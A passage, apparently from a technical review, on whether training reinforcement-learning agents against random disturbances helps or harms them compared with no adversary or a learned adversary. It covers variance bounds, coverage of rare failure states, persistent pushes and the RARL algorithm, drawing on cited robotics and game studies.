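For γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the limit is 1.8, out of a possible return of 10. This is slightly higher than necessary, because the calculation allows the two environments to diverge again at every step, even after they have already diverged. Lobel and Parr's version of the lemma corrects for this and lowers the limit to about 1.65.

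The two remaining brackets correspond to the two ways of losing on a clean test. The first, V₀(π₀) − V_ν(π₀), is how much random moves lower the value of the best clean policy. The larger it is, the stronger the reason for caution. The second, V_ν(π_ν) − V₀(π_ν), is how much random moves raise the value of the policy trained with them, and it is positive only if they help. If the adversary's moves can never help the protagonist, the limit drops to 0.9, or 0.83 with the sharper lemma.

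Caution alone can cause a loss very close to 0.83 on the clean test. For example, a robot crossing a bridge might receive a reward of 1 at every step, with a 1 per cent chance per step that a random shove throws it off and ends its rewards. The bridge is worth 10 without shoves and 9.17 with them. A safe road with a reward of 0.92 per step is worth 9.2, so a robot trained with random shoves takes the road and scores 0.8 less on the clean test than it would on the bridge.

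A loss that is small compared with the maximum of 10 can still be all the reward the robot could have earned. Suppose a robot can either do a job worth 0.8 in total or wait for no reward at a locked gate, which the random adversary has a 1 per cent chance of opening at each step. Beyond the gate, the robot would earn 1 at every step. Waiting is worth 0.83 in the averaged problem, so the trained robot waits. The clean test has no adversary to open the gate, so the robot earns nothing instead of the 0.8 it would have earned from the job.

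The same reasoning limits the harm on a worst-case test if the test adversary is also limited to an interference rate of e. The baseline's worst-case return is no higher than its return against the random adversary, which is no higher than that of π_ν. The worst-case return of π_ν is at most γe/(1−γ)² below its own return against the random adversary, or 0.9 with the same numbers. A collapse like the one from 9 to −10 requires an opponent that can interfere whenever it matters.

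If a measured loss exceeds these limits by more than the usual variation between runs, the protagonist has not found the optimal policy of the averaged problem, so the cause must lie in the learning and not in the objective. The limits are informative only when interference is rare compared with how far ahead the protagonist looks. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the formula allows a loss of 198, although the largest possible loss is 100. Even at γ = 0.9, an adversary that takes over on one step in eleven, as in the driving study by Pan and colleagues, would raise the allowed loss to about 16, when the largest possible is 10. The formula does not apply to the three-route example, because the opponent there is always at the gate and the reward depends on what it does. For most of the published experiments, therefore, the bound cannot rule out the objective as the source of a loss.

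### What more training would do

If the objective is at fault, more data will not remove the harm and may increase it. A robot that has tried the gamble only a few times may still prefer the plain route, but it will choose the gamble more reliably as it learns the odds. The remedy is to change the opponent or the objective. A longer training run can help identify the cause, because if the harm shrinks as training continues, it was at least partly due to imperfect learning.

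The score on the random test is another check. No policy could outscore a protagonist trained perfectly against the random adversary on that test. Yet Purves and colleagues found that agents trained mostly against copies of themselves did better on it than agents trained against the random adversary. The objective cannot explain that result, although the difference in replay methods might. Likewise, random training could not improve a clean score if the baseline had learned perfectly. But *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained with ambiguous instructions and faulty tool feedback also improved on benchmarks without such noise. Those disturbances were more structured than a random adversary's moves, but the gain shows that ordinary training had not reached the best possible score on those benchmarks.

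*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that something besides the objective can do harm. It used 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, many made by adding random noise to the transition probabilities, and averaged results over 500 agents trained for 1,000 episodes each. In many of the noisy games, agents trained without noise scored higher than agents trained in the noisy game itself, though in some variants the order was reversed. Where the noise-trained agents scored lower, random disturbance had done harm even though they were tested in the same game they had trained in. A best response to the noise could not have scored lower than the agents trained without it.

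## The first learning explanation: random moves blur the training signal

One possible reason training in noise lowered scores in some of Bono and colleagues' games is that random moves hide which actions were good. A reinforcement learner credits each action with the return that follows it, but a random adversary changes those returns for reasons unrelated to the action. The learner therefore needs more trials to tell a good action from a bad one. With a fixed amount of training, it gets more of these comparisons wrong and ends up with a worse policy. This last step is the least certain, because a learner with more data than it needs can tolerate some noise.

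The problem can arise without an adversary. Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, trained a program to send computing jobs to one of two equally fast servers. The best rule is to pick the shorter queue, but a standard algorithm had trouble learning it. Jobs arrived at random times and in random sizes, so a good choice followed by a burst of large jobs could get a lower return than a bad choice followed by a quiet spell.

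### How much more data the noise demands

Let G be the return after the protagonist takes action a in state s, and let B be all the adversary's moves from then until the end of the episode. The law of total variance splits the variance of G into two parts:

Var(G | s,a) = E[Var(G | s,a,B)] + Var(E[G | s,a,B])

The first part is the average variance that remains when the adversary's moves are known. It comes from the protagonist's exploration and other chance events. The second part measures how much the expected return varies across sequences of adversary moves, and it is zero when there is no adversary.

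Now suppose the learner tries each of two actions n times and compares the average returns. If each return has variance v, the standard error of the difference is √(2v/n). For this to be half the true gap d between the actions, the learner needs

n = 8v/d²

trials of each. With d = 1 and v = 4, that is 32 trials. If the adversary adds 32 to the variance, v becomes 36 and n rises to 288. A learner that stopped after 32 trials anyway would prefer the worse action about 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent without the adversary, if the errors follow a normal distribution.

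The value of n rises steeply as the adversary gets stronger. If each of its moves has twice the effect on the return, it adds four times the variance, and n grows to 1,056. An adversary can also narrow the gap between actions. If it overrides the protagonist's action 30 per cent of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.7 and n doubles, even if the variance stays the same.

### From returns to policies

Many algorithms never compare two actions directly. A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters of the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, to make actions with high returns more likely. From one episode, it estimates the direction of improvement as

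g = Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · (G_t − c(s_t)).

Here ∇log π(a_t|s_t) is the change in the parameters that makes the chosen action more probable, and G_t is the return from step t onwards. The reference value c(s_t) is usually the average return from that state, so subtracting it from G_t shows whether the return was higher or lower than usual. (c is called a baseline, but it is unrelated to the no-adversary baseline.) Any random change in G_t directly changes g.

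Mao and colleagues calculated the effect for a walker on a line. At each step, the walker moves one place forwards or backwards, a = ±1, and a random push moves it one more place in either direction, z = ±1. The reward is the total movement forwards, so the walker should always step forwards. At the start of training, it chooses either direction with equal probability. The pushes then add

Var(a) · Var(z) / (4(1−γ²)²)

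to the variance of g. With a discount of γ = 0.9, this is 6.9, on top of the 5.6 that comes from the walker's own random steps. The true gradient is 5. To estimate it with a standard error of 0.5, the learner needs about 22 episodes without pushes and 50 with them. If the pushes are three places long, it needs about 270.

Random moves affect methods that learn values, such as Q-learning, in another way. In a simple version, the learner moves its estimate of an action's value a tenth of the way towards each new return. The variance of the estimate then settles at about 5 per cent of v, however long training lasts. The learner would wrongly rank two actions whose true values differ by 1 about 6 per cent of the time if v = 4, and 30 per cent of the time if v = 36.

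Q-learning makes this worse because it uses the highest estimate in the next state as its forecast, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If two actions are equally good, the forecast is too high by an average of about 0.26 when v = 4 and 0.78 when v = 36. The learner then passes this error back to earlier states.

### Conditions that make the blur worse

If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, early training consists mostly of failures that look alike, and the learner depends on a few lucky successes. Suppose success takes ten correct steps in a row and a random adversary has an independent 10 per cent chance of spoiling each step. Only about 35 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded still do.

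Purves and colleagues used rewards of this kind, and their agents took much longer to learn with a random adversary, although part of the delay reflects a harder test. Their use of hindsight replay may have added another problem. Hindsight replay relabels a state that was reached as the goal, but the adversary's random moves may have helped to reach it, so the agent's actions can receive credit for an outcome they did not fully cause. More data of the same kind would not correct that error.

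It also matters whether the protagonist can observe the disturbance. Mao and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker in wind that changed randomly from step to step, and its performance dropped slightly when they removed the wind from its observations. Each gust was similar to the one before, so a walker that observed the wind could prepare for the next gust. Independent shoves can't be predicted from earlier ones, although seeing one still helps to explain what just happened.

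Noise probably does the most damage at the start of training. A beginner that takes one good step is likely to fall on the next, so good and bad actions lead to nearly the same return. This makes the gap d small, and halving d quadruples the number of trials needed. Pan and colleagues delayed their interference for a related reason. But a brief random phase at the start does not always ruin training, because the most successful agents of Purves and colleagues began with one.

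### Telling the value function what the adversary did

If unexplained changes in the return are the problem, accounting for them during training should help. Mao and colleagues did this by changing the reference value that is subtracted from the return. Instead of the average return from a state, they used the average return from that state under the particular sequence of disturbances that followed. The policy could not use this sequence because it had not happened yet, but the training program could record it and use it afterwards.

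The subtraction does not bias the gradient, because the disturbances do not depend on the protagonist's action. For any fixed state and sequence of disturbances, ∇log π(a|s) averages to zero over the policy's actions, so multiplying it by a reference value still gives zero on average. The subtraction therefore changes only the noise, and in the walker example the new reference value removes all of the 6.9 that the pushes had added.

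In the task with two servers, the change cut the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50 and raised the test reward by 33 per cent. Mao and colleagues also tried it on three simulated robots: the walker in wind, a running robot on floating tiles and an arm that followed a moving target. Their test rewards under new disturbances ranged from 25 per cent higher to three times as high. This is good evidence for the last step of the argument, because both conditions had the same disturbances and differed only in the value function. But none of the robots trained without disturbances, so the experiments do not show that random disturbances made a policy worse than training without them.

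The value function had to learn a great deal for this to work. Mao and colleagues found no significant improvement when they fed the sequence of disturbances into a network with memory. They succeeded when they repeated each sequence in several episodes and fitted the value function to it. Such repetition is easy in a simulator but often impossible outside one.

The learner must also use the information correctly. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) analyses teams in which every agent explores, so that each agent's teammates disturb its returns much as a random adversary would. A value function that takes everyone's actions as input can make an agent's gradient noisier, because its output varies with the other agents' actions. The extra variance is at most proportional to the number of agents. The remedy is to subtract the value averaged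 over the agent's own possible actions, with the others' actions held fixed.

For example, suppose stepping forwards is worth 10 if the adversary holds still and 2 if it shoves, while standing still is worth 9 and 1 in the same two cases. The raw values range from 1 to 10, although stepping forwards is always better by 1. If the protagonist chooses each action half the time, the average is 9.5 without a shove and 1.5 with one. Subtracting the matching average leaves +0.5 for stepping forwards and −0.5 for standing still in both cases. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends that an agent's value function leave out moves that have no bearing on the agent's reward, and shows that doing so lowers the variance further when the other agents are exploring.

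### A fixed random adversary or a changing learned one

A random adversary stays the same throughout training, whereas a learned one keeps changing, so old data describe an opponent that no longer exists. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2019) call this instability the critical challenge in applying single-agent methods to several learners. The environment changes in ways that an agent's own behaviour does not explain, and the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer hold. If confusing the learner were the cause of the harm, a learned adversary should apparently do more harm than a random one.

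But an opponent whose strategy never changes can still be unpredictable, just as a fair coin has fixed odds but nobody can predict the next toss. If a learned adversary always shoves a robot to the left when its right foot is in the air, its move can be predicted from the state for as long as it keeps doing this. Its moves then add little variance to the returns from that state.

In the earlier example, the estimate of an action's value after 32 trials against the random adversary has a mean squared error of 36/32, or about 1.1. Against a fully predictable adversary, v stays at 4, so the error is 4/32, or about 0.1, plus the square of any change in the action's true value since the trials. A learned adversary this predictable therefore gives a more accurate estimate as long as that change is smaller than 1, which is the size of the gap between the two actions. Even a larger change doesn't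 alter their ranking if it affects both equally.

Some learned adversaries are also unpredictable. In games like rock, paper, scissors, a good opponent has to randomise, and many training methods make the adversary explore at random. Mao and colleagues tested a learned adversary that controlled the strength and direction of extra noise in the wind. Training against it made the walker more robust, especially in its worst episodes, but high variance remained a problem. Their improved value function raised the walker's reward further.

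There is some evidence from a shooting game that random opponents are hard to handle. In *Reinforcement Learning Agent for a 2D Shooter Game*, Ackermann, Spang and Gardi (2025) found that their agents won 66 to 78 per cent of games against an opponent that chose every action at random, and 76 to 96 per cent against opponents that followed fixed rules. They attribute the difference to the random player's unpredictability. But the agents had begun by imitating recorded games between rule-based players, so they may just have been better prepared for that kind of opponent. The result also concerns opponents faced in testing, so we can infer little from it about the effect of training against a random one.

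Bono and colleagues found that Pong agents trained against one type of computer-controlled paddle did better against a second type than agents trained against the second type itself. According to the caption of their graph, the first paddle tended to follow the ball and the second moved at random, which would make predictable opposition the better preparation even for a random test. However, the article's text gives the opposite roles, which makes the result less relevant here.

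### Inferring what an opponent is about to do

A learner can also try to predict its opponent's moves. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) studied this in a game where two players compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid, earning one point per piece. Each player sees only the cells within a certain distance. The training opponent always headed for the nearest food it estimated it could reach before the learner.

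One group of agents used ordinary deep Q-learning. The other group had an additional network that took up to 50 past observations as input and mapped the opponent's likely destinations. After each episode, the researchers trained this network on the places where the opponent had found food. They had also trained it in advance on games between simple programmed players, because its early predictions were otherwise useless and the agents learned to ignore them.

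The ordinary agents often failed to learn when they updated their estimates from one step at a time. On the map with scattered food and a wide view, all three training runs ended with 37 to 46 per cent of the food that an evenly matched player would collect. None of the runs with the opponent model collapsed. To see whether the model had helped with learning or only with playing, Petran and Edelkamp blanked out its predictions after training. On the map with closely spaced food and a narrow view, the lead over the ordinary agents fell only from 0.57 to 0.53 pieces of food per game against the training opponent, so most of the help had come during training.

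It is doubtful that the additional network helped by reducing noise. It also gave the agent a memory and the benefit of extra training games, and the study did not separate these effects. The ordinary agents also became much more stable when they updated from three steps at a time. Three-step returns include more of the opponent's moves and should be noisier, so the earlier failures may have had more to do with how slowly information about a delayed reward spreads to earlier states than with noise.

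The method also relies on the opponent having a destination. A random adversary has none, and even a perfect model could predict only the fixed probabilities of its moves. Inference can therefore make a purposeful opponent less confusing, but not a random one. Against a random adversary, the learner can use each move only after it has happened, as in the work of Mao and colleagues.

### When noise helps learning

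Noise can also improve a policy, which is the most obvious objection to this explanation. A random push may carry the protagonist to a useful state that it would not have found by itself. Noise may also smooth out abrupt differences in value. On a cliff path without wind, walking at the edge looks as safe as walking a metre away. With random gusts, the expected return falls gradually towards the edge, so the learner gets a warning before it settles on a route.

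To compare exploration, Bono and colleagues listed every combination of state and action in each game and checked which ones agents trained with and without noise had tried. The two groups tended to have tried different combinations in games where the agents trained with noise did better, and much the same ones in games where the agents trained without it did better. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that noise blurs the returns and can help overall only when it leads agents to new parts of the game.

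The kind of noise also matters. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) examines an attack that takes away some of a player's available actions. Players trained with actions dropping out at random scored −1.82 under attack, compared with −2.45 for players without this training. A defence that used a set of persistent random restrictions did not help, and those players scored −2.64. The paper concludes that defences probably need to concentrate on the states where losing an action does the most harm.

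### What should make the harm disappear

If blurred returns cause the harm, the gap between a randomly trained protagonist and the no-adversary baseline should shrink as training data increases. In the example with two actions, nine times as many trials would restore the original accuracy. Larger batches, which average the gradient over more episodes before each update, should also help, although they leave fewer updates under a fixed budget. A value function that takes account of the adversary's moves should narrow the gap without extra data. Harm that comes from the objective would remain after all of these changes.

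More data may not be enough to remove the blur if the learner gives each new return the same weight (a fixed step size), because its estimates then stay noisy however long it trains. In the results of Bono and colleagues, the advantage of noise-free training lasted until the scores levelled off at 1,000 episodes. This lasting gap is weaker evidence against the blur than it seems, because a learner with a fixed step size would also level off with noise still in its estimates. Repeating the experiment with a step size that shrinks during training would help to show whether the blur or something else caused the gap.

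## The second learning explanation: random moves seldom reach failure states

A protagonist can average out noise with more data, but it cannot learn to handle situations that never come up in training. If a robot skids only after several badly timed pushes in a row, an adversary that pushes at random may never cause a skid during training. The robot then never practises recovering from one, so it ends up with the same weakness as the no-adversary baseline. This is a problem of coverage, meaning how much of the relevant state space the training data contains. Poor coverage is a good explanation for why random opposition can fail to help, but it explains harm only with a further assumption.

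### Why many failures take several coordinated moves

A working controller corrects small disturbances, so a single push rarely brings a robot down. Falls more often follow a sequence of moves, each of which makes the next more dangerous. When Shi and colleagues trained an adversary against an advanced controller for a four-legged robot, it learned to turn the robot towards the edge of stairs before toppling it. On flat ground, it attacked straight away. Some failures also required more than one kind of interference at once. Within the limits that Shi and colleagues set, misleading speed commands, false orientation readings and pushes on the feet could not topple the robot individually, but any two together could.

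Random moves are bad at building up such sequences because they tend to cancel out. Suppose each move shifts the protagonist one unit to the left or right with equal probability. If xᵢ = ±1 is the i-th move and S is the sum of n moves, then

E[S²] = Σᵢ E[xᵢ²] + Σᵢ≠ⱼ E[xᵢxⱼ] = n + 0,

because two independent moves agree as often as they disagree. After 100 moves, the root-mean-square distance from the start is √100 = 10 units. An adversary that always moves the same way covers 100 units. The random one would need 10,000 moves on average to get that far, and fewer than one in a million of its 100-move walks end 50 or more units from the start.

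The protagonist's resistance reduces the deviation caused by both random and steady pushes. If its controller removes a tenth of the deviation at every step, random pushes of one unit cause a typical deviation of 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3 units. A steady push of the same strength causes a deviation of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units. A robot that loses its balance at 8 units would therefore stay up under almost all random pushing but fall under a steady push.

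A failure that needs particular moves in a particular order can be rarer still. An opponent choosing at random from nine actions, the number in the driving study by Pan and colleagues, makes a given five-move sequence once in 9⁵ = 59,049 tries on average. In 10,000 tries, it has about a 16 per cent chance of making that sequence at least once. If a hundred sequences lead to the same crash, about one try in 590 succeeds. A learned adversary can do better if it is rewarded for each move in the right direction, because it can then compare nine actions at each of five steps, or 45 options in total.

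Even deliberate attackers can miss such failures. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple a simulated robot that had never trained with pushes. They could push it with a joystick and alter its speed commands, but only three made it fall. In the quickest of these cases, the robot fell after an average of 4 seconds. A learned adversary with similarly limited information and reaction speed toppled it in 1.4 seconds on average.

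### A maze and a pair of tangled objects

Laux and colleagues designed their method for cases where training episodes can start from only a few easy positions but the finished policy must handle many others. The adversary first drives the agent towards states where the protagonist's predicted return is low, and then the protagonist takes over. The two policies are trained in alternating blocks of 10, 100 or 1,000 episodes, so the adversary can keep up as the protagonist's weak spots change.

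In the maze experiment, every training episode began in one square close to the goal. The adversary moved for 100 steps, enough to reach any part of the maze, and the protagonist then had 100 steps to reach the goal. The random adversary moved at random for the same number of steps. The test measured success from starting points spread evenly over the maze, in five runs per method.

| Training | Success rate | Standard error | Mean return |
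|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 27.4% | 3.2 | −3.47 |
| Random adversary | 28.1% | 3.7 | −3.43 |
| Learned adversary, blocks of 10 | 55.6% | 12.2 | −2.21 |
| Learned adversary, blocks of 100 | 51.3% | 12.9 | −2.44 |
| Learned adversary, blocks of 1,000 | 59.2% | 14.0 | −2.08 |

Laux and colleagues also drew heatmaps of the protagonist's return from each starting position after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 episodes. All the methods learned to solve the maze from its left side. With no adversary or a random one, training explored only the area near the starting square. With a learned adversary, the solved area kept growing until it covered almost the whole maze. The random-walk calculation predicts this difference. Each step could cover no more than about one square, so 100 random steps would typically end within about ten squares of the start, even without walls.

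The random adversary had no detectable effect, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one. The difference from the baseline was 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.9, so the data are compatible with a true loss or gain of nine points. The learned adversaries' advantage over the random one was much larger but also uncertain, at 1.7 to 2.2 standard errors. Judging by the standard errors for the learned adversaries, their success rates varied by about 30 points from run to run. The protagonist in those runs may also have learned from roughly twice as many episodes, because it stored its experience during the adversary's training blocks as well as its own.

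In the disentangling task, a seven-jointed robot arm had to pull an S-shaped object at least half a metre away from an O-shaped one without a collision. It trained from four starting positions and was tested from four slightly different ones. After 10,000 episodes in simulation, the baseline succeeded in 90.5 per cent of attempts from the training positions but only 17.0 per cent from the new ones. Nine versions with a learned adversary scored between 18.2 and 39.7 per cent on the new positions. With standard errors of 4.8 to 12.3 points, the weakest of them were indistinguishable from the baseline. Laux and colleagues then tested the best version on a real robot, where it succeeded in 41.7 per cent of trials from new positions (standard error 17.3 points), compared with 10.0 per cent for the baseline (standard error 6.1 points).

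The adversary in that best version was in control for only one step. Laux and colleagues suggest that this was enough because the test positions were so close to the training ones. One step needs no coordination, so a random move might have worked nearly as well. Laux and colleagues mention random shaking as a simpler alternative, but say it usually requires knowledge of the task and does not target weak spots. They did not test a random adversary on this task, so their results cannot show what effect one would have had.

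### How rare failures escape random sampling

Some failures are rare even though they depend on a single condition. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how long it takes to find such failures in two simulators. In one, a trained agent drove a car on randomly shaped tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, a trained agent had to keep a humanoid body standing from randomly chosen starting poses and failed if the body fell.

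They compared random testing to a search guided by a network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting condition. The final agents failed too seldom to train this network, so they trained it mainly on data from earlier versions of each agent, which failed more often. The search drew 1,000 tracks for the driving agent or 10,000 poses for the humanoid at random and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, the search found a crash after 5 episodes and random testing found one after 1,000. For the humanoid, the search took 33 episodes to find a failure and random testing took 110,000. The search typically reduced the number of episodes needed by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid.

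The humanoid had trained for a little under 300,000 episodes. An agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes would see fewer than three failures in that time, which gives it little to learn from. Uesato and colleagues also found that the humanoid's failure rate rose and fell between versions late in training, which they attribute to how seldom the learner saw a failure. They randomized the starting conditions, not the moves during an episode, but a learner facing a random adversary can also see too few failures.

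The problem gets worse as the number of possible disturbances grows. In *Admissable*, Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) hid one sensor input for a whole episode from simulated walking robots with 11, 17 and 105 inputs. Uniform training hid every input with equal probability. Targeted training measured the robot's return without each input in turn every 5,000 steps, then more often hid the inputs whose loss lowered the return most. When tested without the input it needed most, each robot did better after targeted training, and the advantage grew with the number of inputs. The robot with 105 inputs did extremely badly after uniform training.

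With uniform removal, each of its inputs was missing in fewer than one episode in a hundred, compared with one in eleven for the smallest robot. Coverage was poor even though removing an input doesn't require a sequence of moves. But all the robots trained with missing inputs, so the experiment cannot show whether uniform removal was better or worse than no removal.

Training with random disturbances can also improve a policy without exposing it to the worst cases. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated moon lander without disturbances, then trained it further with random forces, misaligned thrust and losses of engine efficiency. The further training clearly improved its landings under most disturbances, although some of the gain may have come simply from training longer. A learned adversary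 could still substantially degrade the landings while staying within the limits of the random disturbances. It changed the disturbance a little at each step, which let it build sequences that independent random draws had missed.

### Why poor coverage alone does not cause harm

A simplified calculation separates harm from a lack of benefit. Suppose a fraction q of test episodes involves failure states, and this fraction is the same for the randomly trained protagonist and the baseline. The gap between their average returns is then

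ΔJ = (1 − q) · ΔJ_ordinary + q · ΔJ_failure,

where ΔJ_ordinary and ΔJ_failure are the gaps in ordinary episodes and in those with failure states. If the random adversary never causes these failures, neither protagonist has practised for them, and there is no reason to expect a gap in the second term. Any harm must then come from the first term, so the random adversary must have made the protagonist worse at ordinary situations.

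One way this could happen is that the adversary uses up part of a fixed number of training steps. If it controls one step in eleven, the protagonist has about 9 per cent fewer steps. When estimation errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, this raises them by about 5 per cent, which would often be too little to notice. If half the steps are spent on useless disturbance, errors rise by about 41 per cent. The damage would be greatest for a learner already short of data.

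Evidence for this premise is indirect. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) says that random disturbances often require a large amount of data, but offers this as motivation for using a learned adversary rather than as a measured result. Amirloo Abolfathi, Yadmellat and colleagues (2021), in *CoachNet*, provide better evidence that the choice of training episodes matters. They trained a network to predict from the first five states of an episode whether a simulated walking or running robot would fail. Training usually stopped episodes that looked easy and continued those that looked hard. After a million steps, the robots failed almost half as often in tests as robots trained on ordinary episodes for the same number of steps. Uninformative episodes can therefore slow learning, but neither group trained against a random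 adversary.

Random moves can make the training signal noisier, and they may also end episodes before the protagonist reaches the later parts of its task. If a random push has a 2 per cent chance of ending the episode at each step, only 13 per cent of attempts last 100 steps. The protagonist then gets much less practice at the end of the task than the baseline does. Its training covers fewer useful states and still seldom reaches the failure states.

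The strongest report of harm in this area comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), in which random forces and torques during training prevented a two-legged robot from learning any meaningful way to jump or come to a standstill. Interrupted practice is a plausible cause, since a push in mid-air can ruin an otherwise good jump. A noisy signal could also have caused the problem. Missing a few rare failures during training would not explain it, because the robot never acquired the basic skill.

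In another case, random disturbances seem to have made a policy too cautious. In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) found that a four-legged robot learned to hop on all four feet at once when random forces above 5 newtons or torques above 3 newton-metres were applied to its body. This gait withstood pushes well, but it wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real machine. The robot had adapted to the disturbances in training, so the harm is easier to explain by the training objective than by poor coverage of failure states.

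Laux and colleagues found no harm from the random adversary in the maze, which also fits this reasoning. The adversary finished moving before the protagonist took over, so it did not disturb the protagonist's actions or use up any of its 100 steps.

### Random pushes that keep their direction

If poor coverage is the problem, a random adversary should become more useful when its moves stop cancelling out. Suppose it picks a direction at random and keeps it for k steps before picking another. After n steps, it has made n/k independent moves of length k, so its typical distance from the start is

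k · √(n/k) = √(nk).

With n = 100 and k = 10, this is about 32 units instead of 10. The adversary still draws its moves from a fixed distribution and learns nothing. Sustained random pushes should therefore close much of the gap between a random and a learned adversary in tasks where the protagonist fails far from its usual path. Another reason to try them is that real disturbances usually persist over time, whereas most earlier research on robust learning used noise that was independent from step to step (Liang, Sun and colleagues, *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, 2023).

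Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came close to testing this prediction. Their simulated robot had to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walked about on the other side of a road. Neither could cross, so the human could affect the robot only by being seen. The maximum return was 6, minus a small penalty for each step. Five robots trained for 800,000 steps near a human who chose every action at random, and all scored close to the maximum near it. Lim and Soh then trained simulated humans to lower the robots' returns. In the worst case, the average return fell by 126 per cent, to below zero. A typical attack was to loiter near a corner, which made the robot freeze on its way to the second box.

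They then trained robots near a human who walked in one random direction for 5 to 15 steps before choosing another. Heatmaps showed that this "natural walk" covered much more of the human's side of the road. The new robots had average returns of 5.27 to 5.60 with all fifteen adversarial humans, about the same as with the human who moved at random. This simple change to the random movement had apparently removed the weakness, even though the robots never trained with a learned adversary.

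Two details limit this conclusion. Lim and Soh do not make clear whether they trained new adversaries against the new robots. If they reused the old ones, newly trained adversaries might have found other weaknesses. They also had no robot that trained without a human, so their results do not show whether the original random movement was harmful or just useless. They offer broad coverage as a hypothesis to test, not an established reason for the improvement.

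Campanaro and colleagues found a similar advantage for persistent disturbances. They added random torques to a robot's joints, either drawing new values at every control step or keeping the same values for a whole episode. They then tested the robots on climbing stairs with a body much lighter or heavier than in training. Robots trained with persistent torques had success rates 53 per cent better on average than those trained with constantly changing ones. Training half the simulated robots each way worked about as well as using persistent torques alone. But a persistent torque resembles a change in weight, so training with it also matched the test more closely. The study included neither a robot trained without disturbances nor one trained against a learned adversary, so we cannot tell from it how much of the gap persistence closes.

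Exploration research also supports the claim that independent random moves cover few states. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) studied an agent whose policy was to walk straight down an open grid. When up to half its steps were independent random actions, it rarely left a narrow band around that path. When it repeated each random action for a random number of steps, it covered much more of the grid, and the same change improved exploration in many other tasks. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) likewise recommends exploration noise that is moderately correlated over time. The learner, not an adversary, made the random moves in these studies, so they support the claim about coverage but not one about robustness.

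Persistence does not always help, and the best duration depends on what the robot has to withstand. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that repeating random actions for durations drawn from a fixed distribution was ineffective in complex tasks, particularly those with much physical contact. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that changing a robot's joint friction, damping and mass about every half second worked much better than keeping them fixed for an episode. Its explanation is that frequent changes stop the robot from relying on one simplified model of friction.

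The results of Shi and colleagues are the clearest evidence against the prediction. They tested four kinds of random push, including a constant force that never toppled a robot that a learned adversary could topple every time. A good controller can lean against a steady push, but the learned adversary could adjust its push at every step in response to the robot's movements. Holding a random push in one direction does not help cause a failure that depends on that timing. Persistence did not solve the problem in the study by Stahlhofen and colleagues either. Each input stayed hidden for a whole episode, but choosing inputs uniformly still spread the training too thinly.

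### Starting from known failure states

Another remedy is to start some training episodes in the states where the protagonist fails. A simulator can place the protagonist there directly, so reaching those states doesn't depend on a lucky sequence of moves. Laux and colleagues note that their simulated maze agent could easily have trained from starting points spread over the whole maze. They needed an adversary because they were interested in real robots, which cannot be reset to arbitrary positions. They did not test varied starting points, so their study does not show how this method compares with a learned adversary.

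Uesato and colleagues did something similar, training their drivers on tracks drawn from a distribution with sharper turns than the test tracks. This cut the failure rate by a factor of about 20. Because the distribution was fixed, this large benefit came from a random adversary by the definition used here. The benefit depended on people already knowing that sharp turns were dangerous.

They also restarted the finished agents from conditions that had caused failures during training. On the humanoid task, this method took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a new failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing and 33 for the search guided by a network trained to predict risk. One humanoid agent had learned to handle every starting pose in its record of past failures but still fell from others.

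## How a learned adversary changes the training

A list of past failures stops being useful once the protagonist can handle everything on it. A learned adversary can keep finding new failures, because its reward depends on how the current protagonist performs. The best-known method is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. It made their simulated robots more robust and sometimes also raised their scores without disturbances. Later replications found smaller gains, and some comparisons favored RARL over random disturbance while others favored random disturbance.

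### The algorithm step by step

In RARL, both players observe the same state and act at the same time. The protagonist receives the task's reward r and the adversary receives −r. The adversary applies forces to body parts that the designer chooses, such as the torso and both feet of the half-cheetah, a two-dimensional simulated runner with two legs.

The designer also limits the strength of these forces. With a limit of zero, RARL is the same as training without an adversary. Pinto and colleagues wanted to raise the average return in the worst few per cent of conditions, rather than across all of them. With 100 equally likely conditions and a target of the worst 10 per cent, that is the average of the ten lowest returns. RARL doesn't calculate this average but uses the force limit in its place, since a stronger adversary can push the protagonist into rarer and worse situations.

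Training alternates between the two players:

1. Both neural networks start with random parameters.
2. The adversary stays frozen while the protagonist plays a batch of episodes and updates its policy to raise its return. This happens a set number of times.
3. The protagonist stays frozen while the adversary plays new episodes and updates its policy to lower that return.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until training ends.

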